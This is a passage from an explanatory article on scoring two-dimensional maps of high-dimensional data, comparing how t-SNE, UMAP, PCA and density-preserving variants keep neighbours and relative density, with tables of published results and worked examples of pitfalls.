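| Data | Points | PCA | UMAP | t-SNE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs, text embeddings | 485,859 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.26 | de Bodt and colleagues |
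| MS MARCO passages, text embeddings | 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Han |
| AG News articles, text embeddings | 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.34 | Han |
| Speech Commands, audio model vectors | 59,387 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Han |
| CIFAR-10, image model vectors | 60,000 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | Han |
| MNIST digits, pixels | 70,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.38 | Han |
| Forest cover records | 59,999 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.62 | Han |
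| Mouse brain cells | 23,822 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.46 | de Bodt and colleagues |
| Human brain cell nuclei | 1,378,211 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Han |
| Human genotypes | 3,450 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | de Bodt and colleagues |

On the three text collections, t-SNE kept about three of every ten nearest neighbours, UMAP kept about one, and PCA kept almost none. An overlap of 0.30 is therefore normal for a t-SNE map of text embeddings but would be unusually high for a UMAP map. t-SNE kept more neighbours than UMAP on every dataset in both studies, and in Han's it kept 1.6 to 11 times as many.

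Chen and colleagues got higher figures for UMAP. Across 66 datasets, three versions that run on graphics processors had median overlaps between 0.34 and 0.38 at k = 15. Many of the datasets are small, which probably explains some of the difference.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On 60,000 MNIST digits, Han found that raising t-SNE's perplexity from 30 to 500 cut the corrected score from 0.37 to 0.18. Raising UMAP's number of neighbours from 5 to 500 cut it from 0.15 to 0.06. Many researchers use PCA to shorten the vectors before running t-SNE, which can also lose neighbours. Measured against the original pixels, t-SNE scored 0.35 when it started from 50 principal components but only 0.20 from ten.

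The last comparison depends on which vectors count as the representation. De Bodt and colleagues judged their map of mouse brain cells against 50 principal components, which held 62.6% of the variance of the selected genes, so the 0.46 in the table doesn't account for any neighbours lost before the mapping. A score for a map of a language model's activations has the same ambiguity if the researcher first reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions.

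### Local and global scores

t-SNE has a reputation for preserving local structure and PCA for preserving global structure. Han tests both claims using two parts of the R_NX curve. The local score L is the value at k = 10, and the global score G is the average over neighbourhoods of 30% to 50% of the data. Both use the chance correction, so they share a scale.

Han proves that the curve has a simple meaning at its midpoint, where k is half the number of other points. For any given point, half of the others are nearer and half are farther. If h is the share of points that the map puts in the correct half, the corrected score is 2h − 1. On 1,999 MNIST digits, the score was 0.328 for PCA and 0.183 for t-SNE, so PCA put about 66% of points in the correct half and t-SNE about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The curve adds little beyond the midpoint, because the score at k equals the score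 for the n − 1 − k farthest points.

G also agrees well with older measures of global layout. Over the 84 maps, its rank correlation was 0.84 with a measure that compares all pairwise distances in the map with those in the representation. It was 0.93 with a measure that takes random triples of points and checks whether the map correctly shows which of two points is closer to the third.

On MNIST, PCA had a G of 0.301, compared with 0.187 for t-SNE and 0.106 for UMAP, although PCA's L was almost zero. On a million passages from MS MARCO, a search research dataset, the G values were 0.283, 0.222 and 0.153 respectively.

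The curves for two maps can cross, and Han calls the k where they cross the *crossover*. For the MS MARCO passages, t-SNE keeps more of a passage's neighbours than PCA for neighbourhoods of up to about 150,000 passages (95% interval 79,100 to 221,700), and PCA keeps more beyond that. t-SNE is therefore the better map for all but the broadest divisions of the collection. PCA preserves those better, but its G of 0.283 is still much closer to a random map's score than to a perfect map's.

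Han's *reversal test* checks whether one map is really more local and the other more global. Treating every point as a separate piece of evidence would exaggerate the certainty, because nearby points share neighbours and one tear in a map lowers many scores at once. The test uses a *block jackknife* to allow for this:

1. Take a random sample of 5,000 points and calculate the difference between the two maps' scores at each point, once for L and once for G.
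2. Divide the sample into 20 blocks of nearby points, using a clustering program.
3. Leave out one block at a time and average the differences over the remaining points, which gives 20 averages.
4. Add up the squared deviations of these averages from their mean, multiply by 19/20 and take the square root. This is the standard error.
5. Divide the overall difference by its standard error and compare the result with a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. Declare a reversal only if one map is significantly ahead on L and the other on G.

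For MS MARCO, t-SNE led on L by 0.213 (standard error 0.009), and PCA led on G by 0.062 (standard error 0.012). The p-value was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. t-SNE's lead on L was measured on the sample of 5,000, so it applies to neighbourhoods of about 2,000 passages in the full collection. With exact neighbours among all the passages, its lead was 0.253.

t-SNE was more local than PCA on all twelve datasets, but the test found PCA significantly more global on only seven. On a dataset of grocery purchases, t-SNE led at both ends. The result also depends on the number of blocks. The p-value for MNIST was 0.012 with 20 blocks but 0.061 with ten.

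A failure to find a reversal can mean only that the result might not extend to new data. Han designed the standard errors to cover the variation between regions of the data, so that the conclusion would extend to new datasets from the same source. For G, they were typically about six times as large as the variation between random samples from one dataset. On the human brain nuclei, PCA led on G by about 0.043. This was not significant (p = 0.16), but the estimate varied by only 0.006 between samples. PCA is almost certainly the more global of those two maps, but it might not stay ahead on other data of the same kind.

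What counts as "global" also depends on the reference distance. Han used Euclidean or cosine distance for the real datasets, and PCA keeps large Euclidean distances by design. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, Han measured distances along the sheet instead. PCA then had a G of 0.24 and t-SNE 0.84.

Han's paper also promotes a program, SR-tSNE2, which has the highest or equal highest L on all twelve datasets. The program directly optimises the order of the ten nearest neighbours, and L measures the overlap at k = 10, so this result is less impressive. The scores and the test don't depend on SR-tSNE2, so anyone can apply them to other maps. Han also proposes a third score, which sets k to the size of each point's group.

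### Which baselines to report

Nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers have to judge a map's score mostly by comparison. The easiest comparison is with a random map, which they can make by shuffling the dots among the points. Its corrected score should be very close to 0, and any other result suggests a mistake in the code. For example, if a program counts each point as its own neighbour, a random map will have an overlap of at least 0.10 at k = 10. Scores for single points vary much more than the average does, so they need a separate test against chance.

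PCA is a useful second baseline because it is fast and has no random starting arrangement. At k = 10, it is easy to outscore on most large datasets, as the table shows. However, PCA had an L of 0.41 on the Swiss roll, so a score of 0.45 there would be a small gain for a more complicated method. At large k, PCA is often the hardest method to outscore.

PCA can still be unstable in small samples. Han made PCA maps of 40 random samples of 5,000 MNIST digits each. G averaged 0.303 in 30 of the maps, but in the other ten the second axis pointed in a different direction and G averaged 0.162. The second and third components of the full dataset have nearly equal variance, so PCA on a small sample can easily swap or mix them.

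t-SNE and UMAP need several runs with different random seeds, especially for claims about the overall layout. Han ran t-SNE three times on 60,000 digits, once from a PCA arrangement and twice from random ones. The standard deviation was 0.0005 for L and 0.038 for G. One run may be enough to estimate the overlap at k = 10, but a difference of 0.03 in G between two methods could easily come from the starting arrangement.

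Similar scores don't guarantee similar maps, either. Chen and colleagues ran UMAP five times on the same 56,962 cells and clustered each map with the same program. Distances agreed closely between maps, with a median rank correlation of 0.94, yet about 21% of the cells typically changed cluster between runs. Anyone drawing conclusions from particular clumps should check that those clumps appear in every run.

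Finally, these comparisons need several values of k, the same ones for every map. For a large dataset, k = 10, 100 and 1,000, plus an average over values of k from 30% to 50% of the dataset's size, would cover most claims people make from maps. The three fixed values need exact neighbours from the full dataset, but a few thousand sampled points are enough for the average.

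## How is relative density measured?

A map can preserve every point's neighbours and still show a sparse region as dense, so density needs a separate score. The usual scores compare the distance from each point to its near neighbours in the representation with the corresponding distance on the map.

### Density from nearest neighbours

To estimate the density at a point, take a ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. The ball contains k of the n points in the dataset, so the density is the share k/n divided by the ball's volume:

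density = k / (n · V_d · r^d),

where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, d is the number of dimensions and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In a plane, the ball is a disc and V_d is π. Suppose a map has 1,000 dots and the tenth nearest neighbour of one dot is 0.5 away. The disc has an area of 0.79 and contains 1% of the dots, so the density is 0.0127. If the tenth neighbour of another dot is 1 away, the density there is 0.0032, a quarter as much.

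The number 0.0127 means nothing on its own, because the overall scale of a map is arbitrary. Doubling all the coordinates divides every density by four and leaves the picture the same. Ratios don't have this problem, because the scale cancels, along with k, n and V_d:

density at A / density at B = (r_B / r_A)^d.

To check a map, we can calculate this ratio in both the representation and the map. Suppose the representation has three dimensions, with r = 1 at A and r = 2 at B. A is 2³ = 8 times as dense as B. If the radii on a two-dimensional map are 0.5 and 1, A is only 2² = 4 times as dense there, so the map halves the density ratio even though it preserves the ratio of the radii. The same comparison works for two regions if r is a typical value for each, such as the median over its points.

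In 50 dimensions, doubling the radius divides the density by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, a difference too large for a readable map to show. Using 50 as the dimension also assumes that the data vary in 50 directions. Most density scores for maps therefore compare radii rather than volumes.

### The local radius

The distance to a single neighbour can be erratic, so Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, proposed an average over neighbours, the *local radius*. If w_ij is the weight of the link between points i and j in the neighbour graph of t-SNE or UMAP, and d_ij is the distance between them, the local radius of point i is

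R(i) = Σ w_ij · d_ij² / Σ w_ij, summed over all j.

This is a weighted average of squared distances. Poorna and Cicerone take its square root to get an ordinary distance, which doesn't affect any of the correlations below.

Take the earlier example of a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 2 and 2 and UMAP weights of 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The weighted squares add up to 1 + 4 = 5 and the weights add up to 2, so R is 2.5 and its square root is about 1.6. With distances ten times as large, the weights are the same but R is 250 and its square root is about 16. The local radius therefore recovers the difference in crowding that the weights lose. (For simplicity, this example leaves out the step in which UMAP combines the weights from both ends of a link.)

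Narayan and colleagues use the same formula for the map, with new weights fitted to the distances between the dots. Their score is the Pearson correlation, across all points, between log R in the representation and log R on the map. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. They report its square, R², as do Poorna and Cicerone. An R² of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. Squaring removes the sign, so a map that showed every crowded region as sparse and every sparse region as crowded could have an R² of 1.

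Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a change in the map's scale only shifts the line up or down. Narayan (2022), in *Similarity Metrics for Biological Data*, explains why any rising line is acceptable. If a d-dimensional ball of radius r becomes a disc whose area equals the ball's volume, the disc's radius is proportional to r^(d/2), which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. (Narayan gives the exponent as d − 2, but setting the area equal to the volume gives d/2.) With d = 50, a tenfold difference in radius would have to become a 10²⁵-fold difference on the map. The score therefore requires only a consistent relationship, whatever its slope.

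Narayan and colleagues also measure density on the map by counting the dots within a fixed distance of each dot, which is closer to how people see crowding. They still compare this *neighbourhood count* with the local radius in the representation, because no single distance suits both the crowded and the sparse parts of high-dimensional data.

### Correlation, slope and ratio

Kazanskii (2026) points out in *DR-SNE* that the correlation can be perfect even when a map greatly exaggerates or flattens the differences in radius. The table shows three hypothetical maps of regions whose radii in the representation are 1, 10 and 100.

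| Map | Radius of A | Radius of B | Radius of C | Correlation of logs | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller copy | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattened | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| B too sparse | 1 | 30 | 100 | 0.96 | 1 |

The flattened map has a perfect correlation, but it shows a hundredfold difference between A and C as a fourfold one, which can be seen from the slope. In the last map, the slope is exactly 1 even though B is three times too wide, because the slope measures only the overall trend.

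Dividing each radius on the map by the matching radius in the representation shows which regions are wrong. The smaller copy gives 0.1 for every region, so it differs from the representation only in scale. The flattened map gives 1, 0.2 and 0.04. The last map gives 1, 3 and 1, so the problem is in B.

Some evaluations use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the radii. *DMT-Dens* (2026), which presents another density-preserving method, reports it. All three maps in the table have a rank correlation of 1, so this score can't distinguish them. A density score is therefore much easier to interpret alongside a slope or a graph of one set of radii against the other.

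### Why t-SNE and UMAP lose density

Both methods choose each point's width so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. *Leopold* (2022), part of the documentation for uwot, an R version of UMAP, includes a test of how this affects density. The test uses two Gaussian clouds of 5,000 points each in 50 dimensions, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP draws them at the same size.

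The reason is that the weights in t-SNE depend on d/σ, where d is the distance to a neighbour and σ is the width. Suppose a point in the narrow cloud has neighbours at distances 6, 7 and 8, and a matching point in the wide cloud has neighbours at 60, 70 and 80. A σ ten times as large gives the second point the same weights as the first, and therefore the same perplexity, so the program chooses that width. In UMAP, the width and the distance to the nearest neighbour both grow tenfold, so the weights again stay the same.

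If the clouds are too far apart to share any neighbours, the finished graph is the same as it would be for two clouds of equal width. The layout step gets only this graph from the data, except sometimes a starting arrangement. Narayan extends the argument to any number of well-separated clusters, each stretched by a different factor. For t-SNE, Narayan also proves that nearly the same thing happens with large random samples from Gaussian clouds of the same shape, even though the samples aren't exact enlargements of each other.

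UMAP's *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* describes UMAP as assuming that the data are spread evenly over some underlying surface. When they aren't, the size of a cluster on the map mostly reflects how many points it has. Poorna and Cicerone tested this with three X-shaped clusters of equal size but increasing numbers of points, and three round clusters with equal numbers of points but increasing widths. UMAP drew the X shapes at sizes proportional to their numbers of points, and drew the round clusters all at the same size.

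The same distortion affects real data. The lung cancer data that Narayan and colleagues used included 9,217 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from blood and 2,861 from tumours. The two groups varied by similar amounts, but t-SNE gave the tumour cells much less space. Its R² for density was 0.004, and none of the t-SNE or UMAP settings they tried produced an R² above 0.05.

A t-SNE map can preserve some density information. Kazanskii found that density in the representation and density on the map had a rank correlation of 0.80 for a small set of handwritten digits and 0.49 for Fashion-MNIST. The scaling argument applies to whole clusters that share no neighbours, so the map may partly preserve density differences within a cluster or between clusters that touch.

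### densMAP and den-SNE

Narayan and colleagues wrote two programs that try to preserve density, densMAP (based on UMAP) and den-SNE (based on t-SNE). Each looks for the map that minimises its base method's measure of mismatch minus λ times the correlation of the log radii. λ is adjustable and defaults to 2 in densMAP and 0.1 in den-SNE. Both programs leave out the density term at first so that the layout can take shape.

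On 68,551 human blood cells, R² was 0.71 for densMAP and 0.00 for UMAP. With the neighbourhood count, which densMAP doesn't optimise, the values were 0.73 and 0.00. On MNIST, densMAP squeezes the ones into a narrow stripe and spreads out the zeros and twos. UMAP's documentation explains that handwritten ones vary mainly in slant, while zeros also vary in height and roundness.

Increasing λ does not always make the map more useful. In the documentation's map of Fashion-MNIST with λ = 5, points from very sparse regions form a halo of stray dots around the edge. In tests by uwot's developer, densMAP usually achieved a good correlation, even on datasets where the map was hard to read. On one set of brain cells, a few very sparse clusters took up so much room that everything else was squeezed into the middle. On a set of 1,000 artificial points, densMAP placed a single point far from all the others.

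Narayan and colleagues checked that the density term did little harm to clusters or pairwise distances. But neither check measures neighbour overlap, which the density term greatly reduces.

### ScaleMAP and the cost to neighbours

Poorna and Cicerone measured this drawback and attribute it to how densMAP adds its density term. The term can work against the attraction between linked dots, while the repulsion stays the same. Once a dot has moved far from its neighbours, the attraction is often too weak to bring it back.

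Their own method, ScaleMAP, changes the distances that UMAP uses to calculate its forces, rather than adding a density term. It divides the distance between two dots by √(r_i · r_j), where r_i and r_j are the square roots of the corresponding points' local radii in the representation. If UMAP's forces would balance for two linked dots at a distance of 1, ScaleMAP's balance at 1 when both r values are 1, and at 10 when both are 10. Sparse regions therefore spread out. The rescaling affects both attraction and repulsion. Dividing by only one of the r values breaks the map into fragments.

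The table shows the neighbour overlap at k = 15 and the R² for density, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Overlap: UMAP | Overlap: densMAP | Overlap: ScaleMAP | R²: UMAP | R²: densMAP | R²: ScaleMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| COIL-20 photographs | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
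| Mammoth skeleton, 3D scan | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Immune cells, gene activity | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Microscope image, spectra | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Bone marrow cells, 8 markers | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

densMAP kept fewer neighbours than UMAP on every dataset, and only about a quarter as many on the bone marrow cells. Its trustworthiness there was still 0.96, compared with 0.99 for UMAP, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed most of the damage. densMAP also cut off more points from their surroundings. On the immune cells, 6.4% of points had none of their 100 nearest neighbours among their 100 nearest dots, compared with 0.8% for UMAP and 1.1% for ScaleMAP.

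ScaleMAP preserved relative density about as well as densMAP and lost few or no neighbours. Its small lead over UMAP on some datasets is partly due to longer runs, because it makes 800 passes through the data by default and UMAP made 200. When UMAP also made 800, its neighbour overlap on MNIST rose from 0.119 to 0.126, close to ScaleMAP's 0.129. ScaleMAP still led on the bone marrow cells, with 0.150 to UMAP's 0.118. Even with extra passes, densMAP reached only 0.082 on MNIST.

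The bone marrow data also show why R² should be reported with a slope. Many of these cells show none of the eight markers, so they are almost identical and form an extremely dense cluster. On the ScaleMAP map, this cluster is visible only at 300 times magnification. The densMAP map looks nearly the same as UMAP's, and the cluster stands out immediately on both. densMAP still has an R² of 0.68, so a fairly high R² doesn't guarantee that a map shows differences in density at anything like their true size. The ScaleMAP map is more faithful, but it looks almost empty at normal size.

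A single radius also contains no information about direction. When Poorna and Cicerone tried ScaleMAP on clusters joined by a thin string of points, it squashed the structure at right angles to the string.

### DR-SNE and independent scores

DR-SNE, Kazanskii's variant of t-SNE, compares the radii point by point. It starts from the *concentration* of each point, which is 1 divided by the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours. It then divides every concentration by the average for the dataset, which removes the overall scale, and calculates the penalty

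(1/n) × Σ (log c_i − log c′_i)², summed over all points i,

where c_i is the rescaled concentration in the representation and c′_i is the one on the map. The penalty is zero only if the map preserves every ratio between radii. A flattened map therefore gets a penalty even if its correlation is perfect.

The user again sets the weight of the penalty, λ. On 3,000 blood cells, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 increased the correlation between the log concentrations from 0.47 to 0.77, and trustworthiness rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.925. At λ = 0.01, the correlation was 0.96 and trustworthiness was 0.90. At 0.1, the correlation reached 0.997, but trustworthiness fell to 0.81 and the clusters largely merged. A map can apparently preserve some of the density profile without losing trustworthiness, but matching the profile almost perfectly lowers trustworthiness substantially. Kazanskii doesn't report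 neighbour overlap, which may have fallen more than trustworthiness did.

DR-SNE optimises concentration, so it should do well on a concentration score. Kazanskii calls this score a self-test and adds a second one that DR-SNE doesn't optimise, the rank correlation between nearest-neighbour density estimates (k = 30) in the representation and on the map. Each cell below gives the concentration correlation first and the density score second.

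| Data | t-SNE | densMAP | den-SNE | DR-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digits | 0.628 / 0.795 | 0.840 / 0.865 | 0.779 / 0.905 | 0.922 / 0.460 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.481 / 0.485 | 0.750 / 0.776 | 0.671 / 0.907 | 0.820 / 0.505 |
| Blood cells | 0.218 / 0.361 | 0.824 / 0.831 | 0.820 / 0.919 | 0.974 / 0.749 |
| Space shuttle sensors | 0.274 / 0.078 | 0.663 / 0.770 | 0.347 / 0.733 | 0.894 / 0.594 |
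| Three artificial clusters | 0.165 / 0.201 | 0.975 / 0.893 | 0.399 / 0.932 | 0.978 / 0.768 |
| Artificial spiral | 0.484 / 0.533 | 0.970 / 0.907 | 0.525 / 0.894 | 0.995 / 0.243 |

DR-SNE has the highest concentration correlation on all six datasets, but on the independent score it ranks below densMAP and den-SNE on all six, and below plain t-SNE on the small digits and the spiral. The comparison was also favourable to DR-SNE, because Kazanskii chose each method's settings to maximise the concentration correlation, subject to a minimum trustworthiness.

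Neighbourhood size is a plausible cause of the disagreement, since DR-SNE optimised concentration over 300 neighbours and the density score is based on the 30th. Kazanskii instead attributes the disagreement to the difference between a length and a volume, but this can't be the reason, because the density score uses only ranks. Sorting points by r^d gives the same order as sorting them by r, so the number of dimensions has no effect on the score.

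Another likely cause is the choice of neighbours. Kazanskii's formula, as written, calculates concentration on the map from each point's neighbours in the representation, wherever their dots are on the map. Suppose those dots are 5 units away, and unrelated dots crowd around the point at a distance of 0.1. The formula gives the point a low concentration, although a reader sees a dense region. densMAP uses a similar shortcut while drawing the map, but Narayan and colleagues find each dot's actual neighbours on the map before scoring it.

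On a seventh dataset, MNIST, all six methods that Kazanskii compared had density scores within about 0.01 of zero, even though densMAP and DR-SNE both had concentration correlations of about 0.99. Poorna and Cicerone got an R² of 0.60 for densMAP on the same dataset, so an error in Kazanskii's density calculation seems more likely than all six maps failing to preserve any relative density.

An independent score can be fairly similar to the objective and still be useful, but it should at least use the neighbours a reader would see. *DMT-Dens* optimises the Pearson correlation of log distances to the k-th neighbour, then reports the rank correlation of mean distances to the k nearest. These measures are similar, so a high score is weaker evidence than agreement with a neighbourhood count would be.

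### Colouring the map by local radius

An ordinary UMAP map can also show density without any change to its layout. uwot suggests colouring each dot by the logarithm of its local radius in the representation. On MNIST, the colours clearly show that the ones have small radii, even though UMAP gives them as much space as other digits. Colouring the dots avoids densMAP's loss of neighbours, and the layout can't distort the colours because they are computed from the original vectors.

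Researchers can also use the same radii to test a claim about density without relying on a map. On their densMAP map of blood cells, Narayan and colleagues noticed that one type of monocyte (another white blood cell) formed a sparse cluster beside a dense cluster of a second type. They then compared the two types' local radii in gene data from two other studies. The first type had significantly larger radii in both (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁴).

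## When does a density comparison mislead?

The density of a region depends on how the model arranges its inputs, but also on the number of dimensions, which inputs the researcher collected and how many neighbours the calculation uses. Some maps with good density scores are very hard to read.

### Radii and densities

Halving every distance in a region makes it 4 times as dense in a plane but 1,024 times as dense in ten dimensions. So if two ten-dimensional regions have local radii of 1 and 2, a two-dimensional map that keeps these radii shows a 1,024-fold difference in density as a fourfold one. To show the full difference, the second radius on the map would have to be 32 times the first.

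A flat map of ten-dimensional data can therefore preserve the ratios between radii or the ratios between densities, but not both. When log radius in the map is plotted against log radius in the data, a slope of 1 means the map preserves the ratios between radii, and a slope of 5 means it preserves the ratios between densities. The correlation is perfect in both cases, so "the map preserves density" could mean either.

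A map can misrepresent density even when it has enough dimensions to preserve it. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) ran UMAP on two clusters of 500 points in a plane, one ten times as wide as the other. A two-dimensional map could have copied the points exactly, but UMAP drew the clusters with similar sizes and densities.

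### Regions of different intrinsic dimension

Most density scores compare radii and leave out the number of dimensions, d. *DMT-Dens* justifies this on the grounds that the log of the density is a constant minus d times the log of the radius, and neither the constant nor a factor of d affects a correlation. This argument holds only if d is the same at every point, but one part of a representation may vary in a single direction while another varies in five.

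Suppose a point in a thin streak has 20r neighbours within a distance r, and a point in a five-dimensional clump has 20r⁵. The distance to the k-th neighbour is then k/20 in the streak and (k/20)^(1/5) in the clump.

| k | Streak | Clump |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.38 |

The streak is more crowded at k = 5 and the clump is more crowded at k = 100. Which one is denser depends on k, so a claim that one is denser should specify k. Converting the radii to densities doesn't settle the question, because the streak's density is per unit of length and the clump's is per unit of five-dimensional volume. Making the unit of distance ten times as long multiplies the streak's density by 10 and the clump's by 100,000.

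The local radius can also be a poor guide to a cluster's width. If 1,000 points evenly fill a ball, the ten nearest to the centre lie within about 1% of its volume. Those ten points extend 0.40 from the centre of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1, and 0.32 from the centre of a ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.5. The second ball is half as wide, but its local radius is only about a fifth smaller. uwot's developer considers a similar pair of balls and doubts that even an accurate map of them would look sensible.

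### Sampling

Density also reflects how many inputs of each kind the researcher sampled. Suppose a researcher maps 1,000 passages of code and 1,000 passages of news, then adds 1,000 more code passages from the same source. The model and the vectors of the original passages haven't changed, but any ball in the code region now contains about twice as many points, so the density of code relative to news has about doubled.

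The effect on a map depends on the mapping method. If the code varies in ten directions, doubling its density shrinks its local radii by only 7%, so a map that preserves the ratios of radii will show the code as about 15% denser. UMAP sizes clusters mostly by their number of points, so it would probably give the code about twice the area. A reader could mistake either change for a fact about the model.

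*DMT-Dens* gives the same warning about single-cell data. The number of cells of each type in a dataset depends on the experiment, and separating a tissue into single cells can itself alter their gene activity. The choice of genes and any use of PCA then affect the distances. The paper therefore treats density as a property of the processed data rather than a measure of how common a cell type is. Density in a text dataset likewise depends on which sources the researcher included and how they split them into passages.

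One remedy is to balance the data by taking the same number of inputs from each group. Sankaran and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 worm cells from each of ten types, though they did so to simplify the analysis and avoid overcrowding the plot. Balancing needs group labels and doesn't fix imbalances within a group. For example, the code in a balanced sample might still be nine-tenths Python.

The researcher can also weight the neighbours. If code was sampled at twice the rate of news, each code passage can count as half a neighbour. The ball around a code passage must then contain 20 others to reach a total weight of 10, which roughly restores its original radius. This method keeps all the data, but the researcher must know the sampling rates.

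Equal group sizes are useful for comparing how varied the groups are, while natural frequencies show which inputs the model receives most often. Neither gives a neutral density, because someone still has to choose the mix of inputs. If a claim about density reverses under another reasonable mix, it is mostly about the dataset.

### Duplicates

Repeated inputs are an extreme case of uneven sampling, and even a few can ruin a density score. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 passages contains one passage 11 times. At k = 10, the tenth neighbour of each copy is another copy, so the radius is 0. Zero has no logarithm, so a program may add a tiny constant to every radius before taking logarithms. *DMT-Dens* adds 10⁻⁸ during training.

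With that constant, each copy has a log radius of −8 (in base 10). Suppose the log radii of the other 989 passages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, both in the representation and on the map, but the two sets of values are unrelated. If the map puts all the copies on one spot, as PCA does, the Pearson correlation over the whole dataset is 0.99, even though the map's densities are uninformative for the other passages. Spearman's rank correlation is only about 0.03.

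Near-duplicates, such as copies of a web page with different dates, cause a milder version of the problem. In Poorna and Cicerone's bone marrow data, where many cells were almost identical, the local radii spanned 17 orders of magnitude. A correlation over such a range can depend heavily on the extremes. The simplest solution is to remove duplicates before drawing the map. Setting k higher than the number of copies also avoids zero radii, but it makes the measurement less local.

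### Edges and neighbourhood size

The nearest-neighbour formula assumes that the density is roughly constant inside the ball, but at the edge of a region, part of the ball is empty. For a point on a straight edge of an evenly filled square, half the disc is outside the square, so the disc needs twice the area to reach k points and the estimated density is half the true value, or a quarter of it at a corner.

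Far more points lie near an edge in high dimensions than in low ones. If points are spread evenly, 19% lie within 0.05 of an edge in a square with sides of length 1, and 65% lie that close to a face in a ten-dimensional cube. Edge bias therefore doesn't cancel out when the representation is compared with the map, because it affects a different number of points in each. uwot's developer suggests that an edge effect explains why densMAP placed one point far from the rest in a set of 1,000 artificial points. The data filled a ten-dimensional version of a triangle, and the stray point had a large local radius.

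Choosing k means trading off noise against blurring. Even where the true density is uniform, the estimate varies by chance by roughly 1/√k, which is 32% at k = 10 and 10% at k = 100. Nearby points share many neighbours, so their errors are similar, and a chance gap can look like a real sparse patch.

A large k obscures small structures. Suppose 20 passages lie within 0.1 of one another and at least 5 from everything else. Their radii are at most 0.1 at k = 10 and at least 5 at k = 50. If the radii elsewhere are close to 1 at both settings, the group appears to be the densest in the dataset at k = 10 and the sparsest at k = 50.

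Tests of *DMT-Dens* on human stomach cells show that the best neighbourhood size, k, can also depend on the score. As the k used in training rose from 5 to 12, the density correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.87, but it had fallen to 0.80 at k = 40. A second correlation, which compares densities within local neighbourhoods, continued to rise until k = 30.

### Nearly equal distances

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. For points from a round Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the distances is about 52% of their mean in two dimensions, but only 7% in 100 dimensions. Local radii also become more alike. A tenfold difference in density means a 216% difference in radius in two dimensions, 26% in ten and 2.3% in 100.

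Minor errors can reverse differences this small. If an approximate neighbour search overestimates the radii in the denser region by 3%, that region appears to be the sparser one. The correlation doesn't reveal this risk, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. It therefore helps to report the range of the radii in the representation, for example the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The spread of distances depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, so distances between text embeddings with 768 coordinates may vary much more than that number suggests.

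### High scores on poor maps

A map can preserve density well and still misplace points. On Fashion-MNIST, densMAP preserved density far better than UMAP, but the share of points with none of their 100 nearest neighbours in the data among their 100 nearest dots on the map was 3.48%, up from 0.11% with UMAP. Poorna and Cicerone call this a conservative count of misplaced points because it misses pairs of neighbours that densMAP has misplaced together. A reader can't easily tell these stray dots from sparse regions of the data.

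uwot's developer notes that the crushed centre of densMAP's brain-cell map would matter less in an interactive plot, where the reader can zoom in, and that a lower density weight might help.

On one of the 14 datasets in the developer's tests, 20 Newsgroups, the density correlation was poor. The dataset contains posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the developer had reduced it to 3,000 principal components. *DMT-Dens* used a version with 100 features and got a density correlation of 0.80 for densMAP, the highest of seven methods. The tests also differed in settings and type of correlation, so the cause of the poor result is uncertain, but nearly equal distances between points in the 3,000-dimensional version are a plausible explanation. Even in the *DMT-Dens* test, densMAP kept only 21% of nearest neighbours, compared with 34% for t-SNE.

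The same dataset shows that a density score can rise sharply while a map gets worse. As the density weight in *DMT-Dens* increased, the density correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.90, but the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a post's newsgroup from its position on the map fell from 33% to 18%. The paper chose settings by averaging these two scores, which can hide the loss of accuracy. The average was higher at the highest weight (0.54) than at the weight the paper used (0.51), where the accuracy was still 33%.

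Preserving density doesn't always break up neighbourhoods. Sankaran and colleagues counted a neighbourhood in their worm data as fragmented if at least 40% of the neighbours were unusually far away on the map compared with other pairs equally far apart in the representation. densMAP had fewer fragmented neighbourhoods than UMAP, and the result held when they changed the 40% threshold. This doesn't contradict the results on neighbour overlap, because a point's neighbours can all stay fairly close while other points move in between them on the map. In uwot's tests, densMAP also tore a Swiss roll noticeably less than UMAP.

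### When neighbours and density disagree

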